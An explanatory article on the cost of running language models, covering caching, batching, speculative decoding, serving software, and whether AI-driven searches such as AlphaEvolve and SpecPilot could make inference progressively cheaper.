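# Using Expensive AI Systems to Find Cheaper Ways to Run Them

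## What it costs to run a language model and how the cost can fall

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. The most capable models are expensive to run, and some are too expensive for most people to use. One proposal for lowering the cost is to have an expensive model search for faster ways to run models like itself, and for engineers to adopt whatever works. OpenAI has reported savings from this approach on its model GPT-5.6. Some people also argue that each saving would make the next search cheaper, so progress would speed up without any extra chips or staff. Both ideas depend on what a model does when it runs and which part of that work costs money.

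### Tokens, weights and memory

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek offers for anyone to download, has about 1.6 trillion weights, according to *AgentX*, a benchmark of serving speed (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). Training sets the weights, and inference uses the trained model to produce output without changing them. A developer pays for training once per version of a model and for inference every time anyone uses it.

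To produce a token, the chip runs the input through every layer of the model, doing multiplications at each one, and ends with a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Engineers call this a forward pass. The serving software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts another pass, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes.

Each pass would repeat much of the work of earlier passes if the server didn't save the results. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, needs two sets of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. These don't change once computed, so the server keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the cache makes the attention work for n tokens grow with the square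 of n instead of the cube.

Inference has two phases that strain a chip in different ways. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In generation, it must produce tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

The difference matters because a chip must fetch a weight from memory before it can multiply by it, and memory bandwidth (the bytes it can fetch per second) is scarce. Google's TPU v5e chip can do about 240 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy because the chip uses each fetched weight on hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens. Generation for a single user needs only about one operation per byte, so the units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

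The usual remedy is batching. The server runs many users' requests through the same pass, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Each request still brings its own cache, however, and the chip has to fetch that too. While memory is the bottleneck, the shortest possible time for one generation step is

time per step = (size of weights + number of requests × size of one cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

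The chapter applies this to Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, on eight TPU v5e chips. The weights take 26 gigabytes, and the cache for one conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes. The last column assumes a cache one fifth that size.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second with the smaller cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 201 | 240 |
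| 8 | 12 ms | 659 | 1,429 |
| 64 | 69 ms | 923 | 3,757 |
| 240 | 249 ms | 964 | 4,529 |

Output more than triples when the batch grows from one request to eight. Growing it from 8 to 240 raises output by less than 50%, and each user then waits twenty times as long for every token. Some of the larger batches also would not fit in memory. The eight chips hold 128 gigabytes in total, enough for about 16 requests with the full-size cache and somewhere past 64 with the smaller one. Meta shrank the cache in later Llama models by letting several parts of the attention mechanism share keys and values, a design choice that developers have to make before they train a model.

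### From speed to price

The cost of a token is the hourly price of the chip divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* uses the same calculation to compare chips. A chip that rents for 3 dollars an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at about 0.83 dollars per million. If better software doubles the output at the same rent, the cost falls to about 0.42 dollars per million. This is a gain in inference efficiency, meaning the output of a fixed quality that an operator gets from a fixed amount of computing.

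At the same assumed rental rate, the eight chips in the table would cost 24 dollars an hour. Running Llama 2 13B would then cost about 33 dollars per million tokens with one user, about 10 dollars with eight users, and under 2 dollars with 64 users and the smaller cache.

A price per token means little without the speed that goes with it. Large batches lower the cost per token but slow down each user's answer, so a user who wants a fast answer pays for computing capacity that sits idle. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* therefore compares costs at a fixed speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user, its estimates ran from 1.41 dollars per million tokens on one Nvidia system to 5.92 on another, and AMD's MI355X chip could not reach that speed.

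Customers care about the cost of a finished task, which is the cost per token times the number of tokens the task takes. A model priced at 2 dollars per million tokens that finishes a job in 50,000 tokens costs 10 cents for that job. A model at half the price that needs 200,000 tokens costs 20 cents.

Not all tokens in a task cost the same. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps, running programs and reading the results. At each step, the agent sends the whole history back to the server. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed on DeepSeek V4 models, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Nearly all of the input repeats earlier steps, so a server that has kept the cache can skip most of the prefill. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model, the hosting company DeepInfra charges $0.098 per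 million input tokens, or $0.0029 if the tokens are already in the cache, which is about 34 times less.

### Four ways to lower the cost

An operator can run the same model faster. One way is to use faster kernels, the small programs that each carry out one of the model's mathematical operations on the chip. Better scheduling also helps. A simple server waits for every request in a batch to finish before it starts the next batch, while a better one adds a new request as soon as a place opens. A server can also cache more and keep it for longer. None of these methods changes the weights, so the model doesn't need retraining. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys well over a hundred methods for managing the key-value cache, covering only those that leave the weights and architecture unchanged.

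Engineers call a speed-up lossless if the output stays the same apart from rounding. The exception is needed because chips add long lists of numbers in varying order, which changes the last digits of the result. *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI system that tunes inference software, points out that these differences can change which token the model picks only where two candidates were almost tied.

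A second approach is to gain speed by allowing small changes in the output. Quantization stores the weights, the cache or both in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the bytes that the chip must fetch, and would shrink the weights of Llama 2 13B from 26 gigabytes to 13. Engineers can often quantize a finished model without retraining it, but they have to check the effect on quality, especially when using very few bits. Jiang and colleagues list methods that store the cache in about two bits per number, but warn that quality is difficult to preserve at that level. Fewer bits do not always make the system faster, because the chip spends time converting the numbers back and forth. The time saving mostly appears where memory was already the bottleneck.

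Distillation goes further and replaces the model. A developer trains a smaller model to match a larger one, usually on text that the larger one has produced. The smaller model costs less per token but is probably worse at some tasks. Its lower price counts as a gain in inference efficiency only on tasks that it does as well as the larger model.

The remaining option is to use fewer tokens per task. Users can save some tokens for free by asking for short answers or capping the length of the model's reasoning. Larger savings generally take more training, because the model has to learn to reach the same result in fewer steps. DeepInfra's page for the October 2026 update of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash advertises shorter output and a lower cost per task, but gives no figures for either. Using fewer tokens doesn't change the price per token, so anyone who tracks only that price will miss the saving. The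 saving also multiplies with the others, so a model that runs twice as fast and needs half the tokens does a task for a quarter of the cost.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is one of the most productive ways to run the same model faster, and it takes advantage of the idle arithmetic described above. It pairs the large model with a much smaller draft model. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, describe the cycle that DeepSeek uses:

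1. The draft model proposes the next few tokens, five at most in DeepSeek's system.
2. The large model processes all of them in a single forward pass. It can do so because the proposed tokens are already there, just as in a prompt, and the pass gives the large model's own probabilities at every position.
3. The software goes through the proposals from left to right. It accepts each with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability that the large model gave the token and q the probability that the draft model gave it.
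4. At the first rejection the software discards the rest of the draft and takes one token from the large model instead. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model. Then the cycle starts again.

Because of the acceptance rule, the method produces each possible text with the same probability as the large model alone would, so a bad draft model slows generation without lowering the quality of the text.

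Li and colleagues calculate the speed-up as the average number of tokens accepted per step, divided by the time a step takes relative to an ordinary pass. Suppose an ordinary pass takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token. If drafting takes 3 milliseconds and the checking pass takes 22, the new step takes 25 milliseconds, or 1.25 times as long. If it produces four tokens on average, the speed-up is 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2.

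With one user, the checking pass takes barely longer than an ordinary one. On an Nvidia H100 chip, Li and colleagues timed the matrix multiplications in a pass of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, at 17.9 milliseconds for one token and 18.6 for 64. This no longer holds on a busy server, because other users' requests are already using the chip's arithmetic capacity. If the step in the example took as long as 2.5 ordinary ones, the speed-up would drop to 1.6, and with only two accepted tokens it would be 0.8, which is slower than ordinary generation. In the same paper, Li and colleagues measured a similar fall in an existing system on the same model, from a speed-up of 3.4 times with one request to 1.9 with 24.

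The number of tokens produced per step also depends on the kind of text. With a small Qwen model, Cheng and colleagues got 5.6 tokens per step on mathematics and 3.5 on chat, where the next word is harder to guess. Their system therefore has the draft model estimate how likely each proposed token is to be accepted, and it checks fewer of them when the server is busy. On live traffic for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, users got their text 60 to 85 percent faster than with DeepSeek's earlier drafter, which proposed one token at a time, at the same total output. When each user was guaranteed 80 tokens a second, the servers produced 51 percent more tokens in total, which by the cost formula cuts the cost of each token by about a third.

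The large model needs no retraining for any of this, but the draft model does need training. That training is a form of distillation, in which the small model learns to reproduce the large one's probabilities. For the newer V4.1 model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a separate stage in which DeepSeek trained the draft model while keeping the large model frozen.

### The same model on different software

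On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that runs its public service, for anyone to use. It combines DeepSeek's kernels with an engine that schedules requests, and it includes the speculative decoding system described above. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*, reports that one cluster running it serves 155 trillion tokens a day. At that volume, even small percentage savings matter. Checking only the most likely draft tokens cuts the number checked by about 30 percent, which DeepSeek estimates raises throughput by 4 to 7 percent at its normal load. DeepSeek says it saves far more by sending only the last 128 tokens of each prompt back through the model's decoder layers during prefill, nearly halving the computation in that phase.

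DeepSeek also put the cluster's revenue at 38 dollars per chip per hour at off-peak prices. The company did not disclose its hardware and electricity costs, so this figure does not show its profit.

Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses*, concludes that the same model can cost substantially more to run on one piece of serving software than on another. The published figures for DeepInfer are weak evidence of how much more, because they came from DeepSeek and nobody had yet benchmarked the software independently. Better evidence comes from cases where only the software or its settings changed and the model and chips stayed the same.

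Quilici and colleagues give an example from running the model MiniMax M3 on an Nvidia system. One setting divided the cache among separate groups of chips, and a conversation that returned to a different group had to go through prefill from the beginning. The server reused 29 percent of its earlier work, when it could in principle have reused 96 percent. In a related test, the same setting gave 0.6 times the throughput of the plain configuration. Nvidia claims a much larger effect for DeepSeek V4 on its Blackwell chips, with up to five times the performance after about a month of software work. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an interest in the claim, and "up to" presumably means the best case.

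The most detailed example involves DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the only model that DeepInfer supports. CNews' *Nodul запустила DeepSeek V4.1 Flash на 2 видеокартах вместо 8* (2026) reports measurements by Nodul, a company that wanted to run the model for programmers on two Nvidia H200 chips instead of the standard eight. Two chips did not have enough memory for both the weights and the users' caches. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning its weights form many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Nodul kept the most frequently used experts on the chips and moved the others to the server's slower main memory.

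With 20 sessions running, each had been getting 5.4 tokens a second. Choosing the experts from public statistics raised this to 17.3. Nodul then recorded which experts coding work used, and rearranging them to match raised the speed to 28.1. Giving some spare cache memory to experts and letting the software move them as demand changed raised it to 36.4. At 3 dollars per chip per hour, these changes cut the cost of a million generated tokens from about 15 dollars to about 2.30 dollars, with the same weights on the same server.

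Nodul could not have used DeepInfer for this, because the software does not run on the H200's generation of chips and the smallest deployment that DeepSeek calls efficient has 128 chips. Companies with different workloads cannot simply copy Nodul's arrangement either. Different workloads use different experts, and an arrangement that suits one is slower on another, so each company has to do the tuning again.

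## The argument and its five assumptions

Few people have the skills to tune a server as Nodul's engineers did. Suppose a laboratory has an AI system as capable as a leading AI researcher, and each answer costs $30,000 in computing. With $3 million, the laboratory can ask 100 questions. It could ask about drugs or new materials, but it first asks how to run the system more cheaply. If the answers halve the cost, the next $3 million buys 200 questions, and the laboratory can use some of those to look for further savings.

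The case for doing this rests on five assumptions:

1. There is a lot of headroom, meaning a wide gap between the present inference efficiency and the best that the model and its chips allow.
2. The system can find improvements that human experts have not found.
3. The laboratory can check a proposed improvement for far less than the improvement saves. It does this with an evaluator, an automatic test that scores each candidate for speed and correctness.
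4. Engineers can put the improvements to use quickly.
5. The laboratory spends the savings on more research of the same kind, and the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. If the model already runs close to the limit of its chips, even a brilliant researcher will find little to improve. Checking is easy for a lossless kernel, because the new program has to give the same numbers as the old one, but hard for a quantization method that spoils one answer in ten thousand. A better attention mechanism may have to wait for the next training run, as Meta's smaller cache did. A laboratory can save money if only the first four assumptions hold, but a feedback loop also requires the fifth.

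### Why the first such system might be expensive

The thought experiment assumes that the first very able system is very expensive, but some well-known forecasts suggested otherwise. In *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong from 26 November, cash and Taylor (2024) compared several of these forecasts. (One of the two writes under the name cash.) They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do, and they estimate how many copies could run at once by dividing the available computing power by the amount one copy needs.

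Tom Davidson, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made one of the forecasts. He estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and that GPT-4 needed about 10¹² operations per token, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. He took 10 tokens a second as the pace of one human worker, which gave 300,000 copies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected millions of copies of a much stronger system.

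The philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives reasons to expect far fewer copies. Developers had begun to improve their models by letting them reason for longer on each task. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times as much computing in training. If developers reach human level this way, they pay much of the cost each time someone uses the system. Each tenfold increase in inference can make the system up to ten times as expensive to use and reduces the number of copies the same chips can run. With a hundredfold increase, Davidson's 300,000 copies would become 3,000.

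That would weaken a feedback loop that Ord describes, in which human-level systems cost much less than people from the start and their owner uses the profits to rent chips for more copies. He thinks there may be a period when such a system costs more than a person doing the same work. Safety researchers could study it then, and political leaders could see it demonstrated before it changed the economy. The number of copies also matters for research. cash and Taylor estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of people are behind current AI progress, and suggest that if there are very few AGIs, humans might still do most of the work.

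Ord cautions that AI systems already beat people at some tasks and lag badly at others, so it makes more sense to compare their cost with human wages one job at a time. Ord also cautions that many methods of spending more on inference reach a plateau, after which extra computing does nothing until researchers improve the method. A laboratory therefore might not be able to get a human-level answer from a weaker model, however much it spent.

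### The price of OpenAI's first o3 result

A costly first result of this kind came in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people and had been very hard for AI systems. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7 percent with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. An attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the higher score required about 57 million tokens per puzzle.

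OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize used the prices of other models, and its estimates changed a great deal. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives the first estimate for the 1,024-attempt setting as about 3,400 dollars per puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model. This put the cheaper setting at around 200 dollars per puzzle, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. The 1,024-attempt setting used about 172 times as much computing, and Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reports its new estimate as about 30,000 dollars. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which lowered the estimate to 4,560 dollars.

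That same month, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 per puzzle. In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, ARC Prize called this a roughly 390-fold efficiency improvement in one year.

| Who or what solved the puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts, first estimate | 87.5% | about $3,400 |
| The same run at o1-pro prices | 87.5% | about $30,000 |
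| The same run at o3-pro prices | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts, at o3-pro prices | 75.7% | $27 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| A paid person | – | about $5 |

The 390-fold fall depends on the last repricing. It would be nearly 300-fold with the first estimate and about 2,600-fold with the o1-pro price. All three figures are based on what customers would pay, which may be far from what the computing cost OpenAI. At the end of 2025 the model still cost more than twice as much as a person.

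The fall in price is some evidence that first results can be very wasteful, but only part of it can count as the kind of gain in the thought experiment. GPT-5.2 Pro is a newer model with different weights, not just a faster way to run the o3 preview. The first cheaper product, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, was also a different version and a weaker one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at its medium one. Cheap methods for this test also existed when the preview appeared. A large group of low-compute programs from a public contest could together score 81 percent on a private set of ARC puzzles. The price of a difficult piece of research might fall much more slowly than the price of a puzzle.

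### "Hours or days"

The idea that an expensive system would quickly make itself more efficient came up in the comments on *Counting AGIs*. A reader, Matt, doubted that anyone would reach transformative AI just by training a model and then running it. He expected the first such system to need every available technique for using more computing at inference, possibly including millions of copies working together. The authors replied that one of their methods allowed for a system that needs extra tokens to reach human level.

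Another commenter agreed that the first AGI would probably use absurd amounts of computing, but expected the inefficiency to fall rapidly, in "just a few hours or days". Because the system would use many orders of magnitude more computing than a human brain, it would have plenty of easy savings to find. Matt asked why. He imagined that the wasteful system would amount to something like one Einstein, which might speed up existing laboratories by a factor of 1.2. He thought the gains would compound eventually, but slowly and fairly smoothly, with an occasional jump.

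The other commenter replied that a new insight into the basic algorithm needs experiments to confirm it and then a complete retraining of the model. Changes to the software around the model also need experiments but no retraining, so researchers can test them quickly and cheaply. The commenter expected substantial improvements of this second kind to take days, not years. Matt was still unconvinced, because the field already had Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, who could make both kinds of improvement, and it had not seen jumps within days. He allowed that the jumps might happen inside laboratories and only look different from outside because companies release models at intervals.

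The comparison with the brain is weaker support for fast savings than it looks. Commenters in the same thread put the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. By Davidson's figures, a copy of GPT-4 writing 10 tokens a second uses only 10¹³. A system that used a thousand times as much would exceed the brain by a factor of 10 to 100, which is a large gap but hardly "many orders of magnitude". More importantly, the brain has a different design. If it is more efficient, that suggests someone could build a cheaper system of equal ability, probably by training a new one. The brain's efficiency is little evidence of how cheaply anyone can run the weights the laboratory already has.

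The distinction between the two kinds of improvement is better supported. According to the research group Epoch AI, which cash and Taylor cite, a large training run commonly takes about 100 days, so a laboratory could fit in three or four a year at most. A software change can go live much sooner. Nvidia's claimed gain of up to five times on DeepSeek V4 took about a month. Gains of this size seem to be most common soon after a model comes out, before anyone has had time to tune the software for it. An AI system that worked faster than Nvidia's engineers might make the same improvements in less than a month.

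Matt's point about Sutskever bears on the second assumption. Laboratories already employ very good engineers to make inference cheaper, and one more researcher of the same quality would add a little to their work. To make a large difference, the system would have to be better than those engineers, run in far greater numbers, or test many more ideas. But the waste that leaves room for savings also makes them expensive to find, at least until the first few improvements bring the price down. At 30,000 dollars a question, a million dollars buys 33 answers.

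### Returns on reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied a more general version of the question more than a decade before the LessWrong exchange. The key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system, or its owner, uses computing power and better algorithms to produce thought, and uses that thought to design better minds or faster computers. The return is how much further improvement each improvement yields.

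Yudkowsky illustrates why the size of the return matters with the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Engineers describe a reactor by k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. A burst of neutrons dies away if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. The same arithmetic applies to savings. If every dollar saved buys research that saves another 50 cents, then k is 0.5, and the total settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 dollars for each dollar saved at the start. If k is 0.9, the total is 10 dollars. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something else runs out.

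Yudkowsky sets out three cases:

- **Below 1, a fizzle.** Here each step of progress takes exponentially more work than the one before. An investment of w units of thought yields a gain of log(w), and reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915 and has already stopped moving.
- **Slightly above 1, a combustion.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested what they made and discovered. AI would add to this growth and raise the rate gradually. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson.
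- **Far above 1, an explosion.** An AI system can rewrite its own algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains, so its progress would be much steeper than human progress has been. This is the case that Yudkowsky goes on to defend.

He says he does not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, and he thinks nobody understands minds well enough to calculate k for an AI system the way Fermi could for his pile. But the reactor does show how delay can slow growth. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because 0.6 percent of them came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the neutrons every tenth of a second. AI laboratories have delays too. If the most important improvements have to wait for a 100-day training run, the return could be above 1 and progress would still be slow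 enough to watch.

Yudkowsky had in mind systems that make their successors smarter, whereas the system in the thought experiment stays equally capable and only becomes cheaper to run. This narrower feedback is an efficiency-only loop, in which cheaper inference buys more AI research labour, which makes inference cheaper again. Its return may differ a great deal from the return on making a system more intelligent.

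### One search, many searches and acceleration

Supporters of the proposal may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that a single search for a faster method saves at least as much money as it costs. A stronger claim is that one search after another will do so. The strongest is that the gains speed up further gains, producing self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises even though nobody adds people or chips. Each doubling would then come sooner than the last, unlike in a reactor with a constant k above 1, where the number of neutrons doubles at regular intervals.

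A simple rule settles the modest claim. A search breaks even when

fraction saved × spending on inference while the saving lasts > search cost

where the search cost is everything spent on generating and testing candidates before the operator adopts one. Take an operator that spends 10 billion dollars a year on inference, and a search that costs 1 million dollars and makes inference 1 percent cheaper. The saving is 100 million dollars a year. The operator has its money back in under four days, and a saving of only 0.01 percent would have been enough to break even over the year.

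Searching can be profitable even with a lot of bad luck. If only one search in 20 finds anything, the average search still returns 5 million dollars. If the saving lasts only a month because the operator then replaces the model, a successful search returns about 8.3 million dollars. If both happen, the average search returns about 420,000 dollars and loses money.

Scale matters even more. For a company that spends 50 million dollars a year on inference, the same 1 percent is worth 500,000 dollars, and the million-dollar search is a mistake. The rule is also a problem for the thought experiment, because a system that costs 30,000 dollars a question has few customers, so its owner may spend little on running it and have little to save. The search makes more sense if the price cut brings in many new users, or if the owner uses the expensive system to make the cheaper models that most customers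 already use less expensive to run.

Suppose that the operator spending 10 billion dollars a year runs one search after another, at 1 million dollars each, and each saves half as much as the one before. The first saves 1 percent and the second 0.5 percent. The seventh still saves about 1.6 million dollars a year and is worth running, but the eighth saves less than 0.8 million and is not. By then the operator has spent 7 million dollars to save nearly 200 million a year, but inference is only about 2 percent cheaper. The next search would therefore cost about 980,000 dollars instead of a million, and that reduction is far too small to make up for the halved savings.

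Searches can also keep paying for themselves for a very long time without progress accelerating. Suppose the first search costs a million dollars, and each search makes inference 1 percent cheaper but needs 2 percent more computing than the one before, because the easy ideas are gone. The cheaper inference doesn't quite offset the extra computing, so the cost of a search rises by about 1 percent each time. If the volume of use stays the same and each saving lasts a year, the first 233 searches all pay for themselves. Together they cost about 890 million dollars and cut the yearly inference bill from 10 billion dollars to a little under 1 billion. Yet progress slows throughout, because an operator that spends a million dollars a month on searches would run one a month at the beginning and one every nine or ten months at the end.

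The first search alone frees 100 million dollars a year, so the operator could afford to search much faster. Reinvesting that money would bring the gains sooner, and progress would speed up for a while because the research budget was growing. But the budget cannot exceed the money the operator has, and the 234th search would still cost more than it saved. The outcome depends on how quickly the searches get harder. If each needed only half a percent more computing than the last, searches would become cheaper, and a fixed budget would buy them at an increasing rate.

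## How an AI system searches for faster ways to run a model

A language model can propose dozens of changes to serving software in an afternoon, but most will be useless or wrong, and someone has to find out which ones work. How much a search costs and how quickly searches get harder therefore depend a great deal on how the changes are tested.

### The basic loop

The first full account of such a search on large programs came from Google DeepMind in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves programs whose quality a computer can score. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes the evaluator. The system then repeats these steps:

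1. It picks one program from a database of earlier attempts as the parent, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material that the engineer has provided.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent and gives the text to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
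5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

The database keeps more than the best program so far, because a search that always built on that program would tend to keep refining one idea. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often helped, even when the researchers cared about only one. Programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model more ideas to combine.

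Testing candidates can cost more than generating them. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of samples from a language model and could only handle programs that a single processor could test within 20 minutes. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing each one. If a search produced 1,000 candidates and each full test took 100 hours on a machine that rents for 3 dollars an hour, testing them all would cost 300,000 dollars. AlphaEvolve lets the engineer put easier tests first and drop the candidates that fail them. If a one-hour test removed nine candidates in ten, the total would fall to 33,000 dollars.

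AlphaEvolve also saves money by using two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and cheap, writes many of the candidates, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggests better ones. The search did better as the underlying model improved, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. This is some evidence for using a very capable model, though it may be enough to use one for only a few of the suggestions.

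Kernels suit this method well because a computer can time them and check their results. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system made one Gemini kernel 23 percent faster and shortened kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

### How SpecPilot decides what to try

SpecPilot, which Li and colleagues described in November 2026, applies the loop to speculative decoding. It starts from "stock", the released software with the fastest settings the researchers could find. AI agents do the tuning that engineers would otherwise have to repeat for each combination of model, draft model, chip and number of users. The agents work in rounds of 7 to 20 hours each.

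Before the agents write any code, a cost model works out where the time goes. It compares the present speed with a ceiling, which is the speed the system would reach if it made the best use of the draft model's suggestions and ran every kernel about as fast as the chip's memory and arithmetic allow. The possible speed-up is a product of three factors:

possible speed-up = (tokens a step could accept ÷ tokens it accepts now) × (time spent in kernels ÷ least time the chip needs for that work) × (time of the whole step ÷ time spent in kernels)

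For Qwen3.8-27B on one H100 chip, the factors before the first round were 1.83, 1.39 and 1.01, with a product of about 2.57. The largest was the number of accepted tokens, so the agents worked on that first. Stock software checks a single chain of drafted tokens. The agents had the large model check a tree of 32 tokens, so that if one continuation was wrong, another could be used. Before the second round, the token factor was down to 1.34 and the time per step was the larger factor, at 1.45, so the agents worked on that next.

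A master agent proposes several ideas at once and gives each to a sub-agent with its own chip. The sub-agent first looks for evidence that the idea could work, using as little compute as possible. For example, it may choose tokens again from the draft model's stored suggestions without rerunning the large model. It builds a new algorithm only if it expects a gain of at least 3 percent. Another agent later combines the successful changes, since many are too small to pass a test alone.

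A set of scripts called the controller, which the agents can run but not alter, determines whether a change is an improvement. It serves the same requests with the new version and the current best on two chips, then swaps the chips in case one is slightly faster. A change passes only if the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval for its speed gain is above 1 percent plus twice the normal variation between runs. This margin matters because the agents try so many changes, 486 across all their experiments. If none of them had any real effect on speed, a test that required only some gain at that level of confidence would still have passed about 12 by luck.

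Each round ends with a final test on requests that the agents have never seen, which guards against changes that work well only on the development requests. Changes that pass are saved in a memory, along with their code and the evidence for them, and later rounds can build on them. SpecPilot has to tune and time an old change again before using it on a new model or chip. By the end, the memory held 140 entries.

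Li and colleagues compared SpecPilot with a single agent that had no cost model. After three rounds, SpecPilot had made the system 2.13 times as fast as the stock version, and the single agent had made it 1.34 times as fast. The single agent kept trying to get more tokens accepted and never tried to reduce the time spent reading weights from memory, which took 80 percent of each step. This suggests that measuring first helped a lot, but the single agent also worked without parallel agents, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

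### A smaller format for weights

Reading the weights led SpecPilot to its most widely useful discovery, a format called W12. Qwen3.8-27B comes with 16 bits per weight. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's rough size) and seven hold the remaining digits. Eight bits can express 256 exponents, but the weights that feed any one output of a layer are mostly similar in size.

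For each output, W12 picks the run of 16 neighbouring exponents that covers the most weights. It stores the start of the run once, then uses four bits per weight to give the exponent's position in the run. With the sign bit and seven mantissa bits, each weight takes 12 bits. About one weight in 14,000 falls outside its run, and W12 stores those in a separate list. The affected layers of Qwen3.8-27B shrink from 44.67 gigabytes to 33.58, and the server can rebuild every weight exactly, which it could not do after quantization.

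The agents could estimate the benefit before building anything. Reading the weights took 15.3 milliseconds per step, and a quarter fewer bytes should save a quarter of that. It was harder to write a kernel that unpacked the weights without using up the time saved. Earlier lossless formats had mostly failed to do this, and one ran about five to seven times slower than Nvidia's standard library. An 11-bit version of W12 would have saved more memory, but the agents dropped it when a quick test showed that it took three times as long to unpack. The first 12-bit kernel made the whole system 7.6 percent faster, and a revised one added 6.3 percent.

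Even without speculative decoding, W12 made decoding 19 to 28 percent faster on four models with one request, and 13 to 20 percent faster with 32 requests. On Qwen3.8-27B it freed enough memory to double the room for users' caches, so a server can take larger batches. As far as Li and colleagues know, no earlier lossless format had beaten Nvidia's library on the H100. This is fairly good evidence for the second assumption, that an AI system can find improvements that experts have missed, although people designed the cost model and the tests that guided the agents.

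### What the search achieved and what it cost

The table gives speeds relative to plain decoding, which produces one token per pass.

| Setting | Stock speculative decoding | SpecPilot |
|---|---|---|
| One request, Qwen3.8-27B, RTX PRO 6000 chip | 4.46 | 10.87 |
| One request, Muse-Glimmer-30B, RTX PRO 6000 chip | 4.69 | 10.63 |
| One request, Qwen3.8-27B, H100 chip | 3.95 | 8.86 |
| 16 to 24 requests, Qwen3.8-27B, H100 chip | 1.94 | 3.93 |
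| 24 to 32 requests, Qwen3.5-4B, H100 chip | 1.51 | 3.77 |
| 16 to 48 requests, Gemma-4-12B, H100 chip | 0.68 | 2.09 |

In the last row the stock method was slower than not using speculative decoding at all.

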